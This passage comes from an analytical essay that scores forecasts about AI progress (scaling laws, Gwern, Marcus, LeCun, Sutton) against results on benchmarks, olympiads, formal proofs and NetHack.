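N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Hoffmann's group estimated E at about 1.69, well above the older formula's 1.24. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different collections of text, but they show how much a long extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve. The new formula also changed how companies spent their compute. Kaplan's group had recommended using most of any increase to train larger models, while Hoffmann's group found that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion.

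Both formulas assume a plentiful supply of new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extended the Chinchilla formula to cases where text is scarce and a model has to read the same material several times:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token equal probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is ln 50,257, or about 10.8. D now counts only distinct tokens, while T counts every token the model reads, including repeats. The three parts of h measure the extent to which the model is too small, has trained too briefly, or is too large for its data. If E were 1.7 and h were 0.05, the loss would be 1.7 + 9.1 × 0.05/1.05, or about 2.13.

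More training doesn't reduce the third part of h, and a larger model increases it. So with a fixed stock of text, there is a best model size, and even unlimited compute can't bring the loss down to E. Bryant and Liu tested their formula by fitting it to some training runs and predicting others that used more compute or more data. It had a smaller typical error than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons.

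### The scaling hypothesis as a forecast

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. Gwern tried to connect the two in a 2020 essay, arguing that people's writing is a kind of "data exhaust" that reflects their knowledge of logic, causes and other people. A model that predicts this writing better and better must therefore eventually learn some of that knowledge. Gwern describes the stages of this learning in bits per character, another way of stating the loss.

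| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how to punctuate |
| About 2 | How to write sentences that start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person |

The later stages make very little difference to the loss. One of Gwern's examples is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't tell whether "he" or "she" should follow loses one bit on that choice, or only 0.014 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Gwern argued that reasoning and common sense lie in small differences like this, so a modest fall in the loss could bring large gains in ability.

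Gwern defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that, once researchers have a design that scales, training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. He contrasted it with the view he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers would have to invent and tune the parts of an intelligent system one by one. He also predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable, at perhaps \$10 million to \$100 million each. But he was badly wrong to think that few organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

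The hypothesis has a more serious weakness as a forecast, because it predicted the direction of progress but not when particular skills would appear. Gwern knew of nobody who had correctly predicted, in numbers, when GPT-3's new abilities would appear, and could not say which abilities another thousandfold increase in compute would bring.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up from May 2022, made predictions about the next two years, which were easier to check. Gwern correctly expected programs to become good at generating video. He also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared six months later and its rivals soon followed, and Gwern now calls that expectation his most important wrong prediction. He also forecast that models would learn continually, without forgetting, once developers kept training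 them on new data. In a later note, he says research still supports this, but developers don't yet do it in practice.

### Forecasts that carried numbers

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests, with a \$5,000 prize pool for each. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

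| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in 2022, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score just over 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

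The forecasters weren't too cautious about everything in the contest, since progress on recognising deliberately altered images was somewhat slower than they expected. Google also released its MATH result on the last day that counted. If it had released the result a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better without having understood anything more.

Forecasters did better a year later. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his own forecast. He ranked the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, and finally the contest's original forecasters. The original forecasters' median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published methods should give 74.2%.

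By 2025 the errors were smaller still, but most were in the same direction. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median was 20 points too low. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but some respondents had useful late information. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that while the survey was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

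These contests included no hand-built systems, so they measure how fast language models improved, not whether general methods beat hand-built ones. Scale also wasn't the only explanation given for the improvement. Steinhardt attributed the 2023 gain on MMLU mainly to larger models, but about 8 of the 18 points gained on MATH that year to training on step-by-step solutions.

### Marcus and LeCun in 2022

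Gary Marcus made the best-known contrary forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He argued that scaling laws are observed trends, like Moore's law, and may stop holding. They also describe how well a model predicts words, which he distinguished from comprehension. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 gained little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone adding a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

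Google's MATH result came less than four months after Marcus's essay. By August 2026, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. He was right that nobody could guarantee the trend would continue, but wrong to suspect that reasoning was already close to its limit.

Marcus's proposed remedy has done better. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software does. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 article pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code, which the forecasting contest didn't allow. Running code is symbol manipulation, so the result supports Marcus. It also partly supports Sutton, because the model had learned to use a general tool and nobody had to write rules for each kind of problem.

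Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests, and harder to settle. His opponents also made forecasts that failed. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

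Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained only on words would never reach a human level of understanding, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their reason, as summarised in The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, was that most human and animal knowledge never takes the form of words.

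That forecast is now hard to test, because the leading models also learn from pictures and by trial and error. LeCun gave a more testable example in an interview in early 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explained this, so no language model would learn it from text, however powerful. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than LeCun thought, though answering questions about objects is much easier than handling them.

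### A finance model against a general one

The success of language models also raises the question of whether one general model can replace specialised ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from financial documents that the company had collected over decades. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

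| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Answering questions about figures in company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

The scores are out of 100. GPT-4 did best on three of the four tasks, with its largest leads in judging news and answering questions that required calculation. On the fourth, a much older and smaller statistical model trained on similar agreements scored about 83, well ahead of both large language models. Specialisation still helped where the task was narrow and someone had labelled suitable examples.

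The comparison is rough because Bloomberg never released its model, so Li's group couldn't run both on exactly the same questions. GPT-4 also had far more compute, perhaps a hundred times as much by outside estimates. A finance model with GPT-4's budget might have won, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. But Bloomberg had to choose between building a model and renting one, and the gap in budgets was one reason to rent. The result is little evidence about hand-built knowledge, since both models learned what they knew from text.

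### Does human text count as hand-built knowledge?

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a doubtful example of the bitter lesson. He granted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that the supply of text limits their growth. He argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen if it acts. He expected systems that learn from experience to surpass them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying on human knowledge and being overtaken.

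Sutton repeated the argument in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He had founded a company, Oak Lab, with Javed, his former student. He put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and called it an oddity of the current field that learning stops when training ends: "All learning is continual." Sutton and Javed think the world is far more complex than any system or simulation of it, so a system must keep correcting what it has learned. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic (computer-generated) data "a big mistake".

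The usual argument for counting large language models as a success is that their training text is data, not hand-built knowledge. Cyc's staff wrote down facts such as that kettles heat water. OpenAI used a general procedure to extract such knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes. The same procedure works on computer code, protein sequences and recorded speech.

Sutton's 2019 essay supports this reply. In it he counts speech recognition and computer vision as victories for general methods, although the winning speech systems learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the vision networks from pictures that people had labelled. If human data disqualifies language models, it also disqualifies those systems, and two of his four fields no longer support his argument. The end of the essay, however, supports his present view, because he asks there for systems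 that can make discoveries as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask what limits further progress. People run out of time to write rules by hand long before they run out of text, and a system stops improving from either source once the supply ends. Bryant and Liu's formula describes the limit for text: a fixed stock of it sets a floor that extra compute cannot lower. Sutton is right that imitating people doesn't scale indefinitely. But calling text hand-built knowledge obscures the difference between Cyc's 30 million assertions and the trillions of words a language model learns from without anyone encoding them.

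Some training material is closer to Sutton's description of hand-built knowledge. After the first stage of training, companies pay people to write example answers and to choose the better of two replies. These people supply knowledge specifically for the machine, much like the workers who labelled ImageNet.

### What trial-and-error training changes

Since 2024, the leading companies have also trained language models heavily by reinforcement learning. For example, a model might make sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem and solve it in four of them. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. The model learns from the results of its own actions, and more compute allows more attempts.

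In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions written by people at this stage. The model's score on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training resembles that of the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself.

This weakens Sutton's objection but doesn't remove it. R1-Zero began with a model that had already learned from human text, and nobody has shown that a system can reach similar results in language without that start. People still choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers, and answers are much easier to check in mathematics than in running a business. A released model can keep notes on its work and read them later, but the work doesn't normally change its parameters, which stay fixed until the next round of training.

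### What each side expects next

Supporters of scaling expect language models to keep improving with more compute, more trial-and-error training and new kinds of data. Several years of rising spending with little improvement on new tests would count against this view. So would a system that learned without human text and beat the best language models at ordinary office work.

Sutton expects such a system. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. One obstacle is that a network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that it can keep learning. His case would weaken if language models learned to update themselves during use after modest changes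 to their training, as Gwern forecast in 2022, or if Oak Lab's own systems needed to start from human text. He has set no deadline, and his estimate of a quarter of intelligence can't be checked because he gives no way to measure it.

LeCun now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He favours world models, which predict how a situation will develop and how actions would change it, while leaving out unnecessary detail. In that conversation he suggests training a network to predict what happens inside a small cube of a physical simulation, then using many such cubes to model something much larger. His forecast would look weak if robots that rely mainly on language models became dependable household helpers before robots with his kind of world model did. Marcus's forecast is harder to prove wrong, because he can count any language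 model that uses a calculator or runs code as a hybrid.

### Verdict

| Mark | Sutton, if text is data | Sutton, if text is human knowledge | Gwern in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Open | Full |
| Date | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | Full | Open | Half |
| Generality | Half | None | Half |

If text counts as data rather than hand-built knowledge, language models are a clear success for Sutton's 2019 claim. They beat hand-written systems at language and common sense by learning with a great deal of compute. Their methods are only partly general, however, because people designed the transformer, selected the text and wrote some of the training examples.

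If text counts as human knowledge, today's leading language models belong to the side that Sutton expects to lose. In that case, neither the forecast's outcome nor its mechanism can be judged until a system that learns from its own experience has overtaken them or had a fair chance to. Counting language models as a success for the forecast fits Sutton's own examples better, and it matches the definition of hand-built knowledge used for the other cases.

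Gwern gets half credit for mechanism because better data and trial-and-error training contributed a lot alongside scale. Marcus gets no credit for outcome because reasoning kept improving, but half credit for mechanism because many of the best systems run code. LeCun was wrong about the table, but his general forecast about text-only systems remains open.

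## Mathematics and programming contests: specialist systems against general models

Most tests of language models don't compare them with hand-built systems. Olympiads for school students allow a more direct comparison, because the problems are new each year and every entrant faces the same rules. In both programming and mathematics, a system with important hand-designed parts attempted the 2024 olympiad, and a more general model soon did better.

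### The informatics olympiad

Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics have ten hours to write programs that solve six problems. Each problem has several subtasks, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy that its engineers designed for choosing what to submit:

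1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. The system ran the programs on 256 of them per subtask and grouped together programs that always gave the same outputs.
3. It ranked the groups using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
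4. It submitted the top program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI later ran o3, a newer model, on the same six problems without this strategy. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points.

| Model | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score |
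|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Most computation spent | 50 | 396 |

The third row shows that o1-ioi had already written programs good enough for gold. The hand-designed strategy recovered only about a quarter of the 206 points that random selection missed. o3 had learned to do some of this checking itself. For hard problems, it often wrote both a fast program and a slow but simple one, then compared their outputs.

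Although o3 made far fewer attempts, OpenAI didn't publish how much computation each one used, and o3 had also received much more training. It did not compete live, although the olympiad took place after its training data ended. OpenAI also changed the model and the strategy together, and gave no score for o3 with the old strategy. The result therefore shows that a better model more than made up for losing the old strategy, but that strategy might still have improved o3's score.

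Ratings on the programming site CodeForces separate the two effects better. The full hand-designed strategy raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214, while o3 reached 2724 without it.

Hand-designed strategies still helped teams with weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used similar grouping and ranking to bring a freely downloadable model to gold level on the 2025 problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a model scored 280 after training on example solutions and 291 after reinforcement learning. Five rounds of a procedure for refining its answers then raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

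### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted that year's problems with two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a geometry engine whose rules people wrote. Together they can prove, for example, that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too.

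1. Someone translates the problem into a formal language for geometry.
2. The engine derives every fact it can from its rules, such as the conditions under which two triangles are congruent.
3. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram. Here it might suggest D, the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine tries again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C must be equal.
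5. If the engine is still stuck, the model suggests another addition.

The language model makes guesses and the engine constructs the proof, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false result. The model learned to guess from artificial problems that the engine had helped generate.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for its predecessor. Its formal language, which people designed by hand, could express 88% of the problems, up from 66%. The system failed on 16% of the problems, and three quarters of those were ones the language could not express.

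Hand-built methods were also stronger in geometry than AlphaGeometry's fame suggests. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined it with rules like those in AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. The combination used no neural network and very little computing power, and it solved 21 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 25 for the original AlphaGeometry. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised its total to 27, about one more than an average gold medallist.

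AlphaProof handled the other subjects. It searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and it improved by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero did. According to Lean's project timeline, it also used Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the 2024 problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, together scoring 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal languages, and some of the solutions took days.

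### Gold in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model read the official problems, kept to the contestants' time limits, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei said the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini also scored 35 with proofs in ordinary language, though its developers had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems.

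Within a year, general language models had outscored the 2024 specialist systems without a geometry engine or a formal language. The seven-point lead is an imprecise measure because the problems differed between the two years and the computing budgets were undisclosed. Aristotle, a specialised system that the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems.

### Scoring the forecasts

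In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in its 2022 tournament, the corresponding figures were 8.6% for subject experts and 2.3% for superforecasters.

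The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |

All four scored much worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. But events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen, so one result can't show whether 8% was unreasonable. It can only favour some forecasters over others. Yudkowsky had given gold twice Christiano's probability, so the result favours him over Christiano by two to one. If AI had failed to win gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. The actual result favours the experts over the superforecasters more strongly, by nearly four to one.

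Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. His rule for choosing that problem usually picked number 6, but it picked number 3 if that was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved number 6 but not number 3. In 2025 the rule picked number 6, which both gold-level language models missed. Christiano's forecast therefore did well, scoring 0.002.

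These forecasts were about when AI would succeed and didn't specify a method. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. But one commenter on the bet, a former jury member for another mathematics contest, expected a dedicated geometry solver to earn up to 14 points, leaving a program to earn the rest on easier problems in other subjects. That resembles DeepMind's approach in 2024 more than it resembles the language models that won gold in 2025.

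### From olympiad problems to open ones

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. In 2026 AI began solving famous problems that nobody had solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the sequence. In May OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a question about points in a plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

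On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero. Those locations determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing.

Forecasters had again expected slower progress. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, for a Brier score of 0.81. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Some users had probably not updated old forecasts, so users' real expectation overall may have been somewhat earlier, though not 2026.

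### Is Lean hand-built knowledge?

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Checking it required three human-made things, which contain different amounts of knowledge.

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically. It works for any branch of mathematics, so it is comparable to the rules of Go, which AlphaGo Zero's designers also had to supply.

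Mathlib contains much more hand-built knowledge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, says it has over two million lines, written over several years by hundreds of people or more. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how people added the theory of the zeta function, one part of that work. The proof builds directly on definitions and theorems that people had already formalised in Mathlib.

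Loeffler and Stoll's project also supplied the last item, the formal statement of the hypothesis. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intend. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully examined Mathlib's version. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

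People may not have to write the next such library. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with limited human guidance. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a shorter version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days after the original. It has about 76,000 lines, making it some 220 times shorter, so line counts are weak evidence of how much knowledge a proof contains or who supplied it.

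Marcus considers the result a special-purpose achievement, like Deep Blue's, that may not carry over to other fields. The comparison fits Lean and Mathlib, which would be little help in medicine or business, but it doesn't fit Claude. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. Marcus's better argument is that proofs are easy to check, since few other fields offer such a clear test.

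### What the human guide contributed

In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided Claude's work on the proof. He was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and he directed the work to the right situation for doing so. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. The work drew on an earlier OpenAI result from 6 October and finished on 16 November.

Claude's later contributions went beyond routine calculation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, traces the main difficulty to a single estimate about prime numbers. The estimate uses long chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To study primes up to X, the proof needs a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length and expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

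Nobody has measured how far Claude would have got alone. The closest thing to a test was in August, when Anthropic says Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and found a new result about the zeta function instead of a proof. That suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, though in August Claude also lacked OpenAI's October result. One earlier failure is not enough to establish Marcus's stronger claim that current AI could not have found the proof on its own.

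### Verdict

The marks are for Sutton's claim.

| Mark | Informatics olympiad (o3) | Mathematical olympiad (2025 language models) | Riemann hypothesis (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Full | Full |
| Date | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | Full | Full | Half |
| Generality | Half | Half | None |

Aristotle also relied heavily on learning and search, so its result doesn't lower the outcome mark for the mathematical olympiad. The result is still evidence against the separate claim that one general system will replace specialised ones. The olympiad models get half credit for generality, as other language models do, and for the same reasons.

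The Riemann proof gets half credit for mechanism because Alpöge's choice of direction appears to have mattered as well as Claude's learning and computation. It gets no credit for generality, which is the most debatable mark. The proof that the Lean community certified rests on Mathlib, a large body of hand-written knowledge, and Deep Blue was denied credit for generality under the same rule. The olympiad models needed no formal library, and Claude may have found the argument without relying on one, but nobody could have checked the proof's 17 million lines by hand. A proof that used a library written by AI would earn half credit for generality.

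## NetHack and the programs around language models

An olympiad problem takes a few hours, but a game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and one mistake near the end can lose it. No language model can process such a long game at once, so it needs a harness, a program around the model that gives it tools and memory. People wrote the early harnesses by hand, much as OpenAI's engineers designed the strategy for o1-ioi.

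NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in letters and symbols. The player descends about 50 levels, takes the Amulet of Yendor, carries it back to the top and offers it to a god. The game generates a new dungeon each time, with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and death is permanent. Keen players often read the source code to work out how to win.

Because death in NetHack is permanent, even a small chance of dying in each encounter greatly reduces the chance of winning. If a full game contained 500 dangerous encounters (an invented figure), a player with a 99% chance of surviving each one would win only 0.7% of games, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. At 99.9%, the player would win 61%. A program can therefore improve for years without winning, then start to win after one more improvement.

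### The 2021 challenge

Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, describe a contest that set hand-written programs against neural networks. Entrants could write rules, train a network or combine the two. The game rotated the character through roles such as Valkyrie and Tourist, so a program that could play only a strong fighter would do badly. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. The contest drew 483 entrants, and each final submission played 4,096 games.

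| Team | What people wrote | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | All its strategies | Nothing |
| RAPH | Exploring, eating and managing equipment | Fighting |
| KakaoBrain | A simplified set of actions, and special rewards for five roles | How to play |
| Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 | The network and its inputs | How to play |

The winner, AutoAscend, scored 34 possible actions in a fight and took the one with the highest score. The actions included moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, and writing the word "Elbereth", which wards off many monsters. AutoAscend also had hand-written rules for eating. The character ate fresh, safe corpses until full, ate stored rations when hungry, and prayed when fainting, at most once every 500 turns.

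Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median score was about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry according to Hambro and colleagues. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four times. The two estimates probably differ because of what each source counts as neural, since RAPH won the neural prize but used a network only for fighting.

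No entry came close to winning the game. Human players who win score about 7 million points on average, some 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. The ranking rewarded caution, and several programs stayed on the first level or stopped once they had enough points. The contest therefore compared ways of playing the early game, where a few sound rules help a lot.

### Why the neural programs lost

Piterbarg and colleagues tested three explanations for why hand-written programs played NetHack better than neural networks. The programs divide the game into strategies, which most networks did not do. The programs also read the screen with purpose-built code, which a bigger or better-designed network might match. Finally, they correct their mistakes, which a network might learn to do by trial and error.

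To test these ideas, the researchers changed AutoAscend to record which of its 11 strategies chose each action. They collected over 100,000 of its games and trained networks to copy its play.

| Program | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A network of an older design (LSTM) that copies AutoAscend's actions | 658 |
| The same network, which also copies the choice of strategy | 931 |
| A network that adds a transformer and copies only actions | 1,318 |
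| The older design with strategies, then reinforcement learning | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 |

Each change helped, but combining them gave less than the sum of their separate gains. Copying the choice of strategy made the transformer version worse, and reinforcement learning barely improved it. Doubling the transformer's size lowered its score. More training games brought diminishing gains, and scores levelled off at about 1,000.

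Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap. Their evidence supports this for networks that learn by copying one program, but they tested only at modest scale. Their largest network had 99 million parameters and trained for two days on one graphics processor, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. They did not test whether a much larger model trained on other material would do better.

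### How a language model won

On 30 January 2026, in the technology blog *Vaguely Aligned*, Kenny presented a new harness for playing NetHack with language models. It gave the model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring, and a system for keeping notes. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness's best result came from GPT-5.2, which reached 12.6% in one of 37 games. This percentage is the chance that a human player who had got equally far would win, which BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* derives from records of human games.

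Kenny had been convinced that a language model would need a carefully hand-built harness to win NetHack. In September, Kenny let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build its own harness, and neither wrote nor read any of the code. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra came close on its first attempt and won on its third, on 21 September, after 37,140 game turns. The harness sent actions in batches, handled tedious tasks with helper programs and kept notes in files. As far as Kenny could determine, no language model had won before.

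The harness seems to have mattered a lot. Fox and colleagues note that Astra's best score in five games with BALROG's standard agent was 20.6%. That agent shows the model only the last 16 observations and gives it no tools. Other conditions also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Astra needed a good harness and could write one.

Astra also had the advantages of playing a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and being able to consult the game's source code. Its one win in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 1% to 90%.

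Even so, the easy character doesn't explain the result. AutoAscend's final submissions played up to 12,288 games without a win. If the 13 roles came up equally often, it played a Valkyrie in over 900 of them. Only about one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, and a similar share reached the tenth level. AutoAscend had much less computing time per game, but more time would not have given it rules for the later levels.

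Hand-written bots had won NetHack before. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count two such wins by 2020, both in an earlier version of the game. One of the bots, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick the developers soon blocked. Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had won the version used in their contest. Astra's win was the first by a language model, in a version without the weaknesses earlier bots had exploited.

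### Search with programs written by AI

Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, a company that tests software by searching for sequences of inputs that make it fail. Its staff have used NetHack to develop their search since 2020. In November 2026 they announced that the search could find a winning sequence within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. In the games it won, the median time was under two minutes. The company reported these figures itself, in an article that also promotes its product.

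A person or an AI agent writes a program that partly describes how to do the task, and the search fills in the rest. Antithesis gives AI agents much of the credit for the speed. The combination resembles AlphaGo's, in which learned knowledge guided the search, except that here the knowledge is code.

Finding one winning sequence by search is much easier than winning a game in a single attempt. The search can try many continuations of the same game and needs only one to succeed, while a player on a public server gets one try. If each continuation had a one in a thousand chance of winning, 5,000 of them would produce at least one win 99% of the time. Antithesis's result is strong evidence for search with plenty of computing power, but it can't be compared with Astra's win as a success rate because the tasks were different.

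### The Minecraft win

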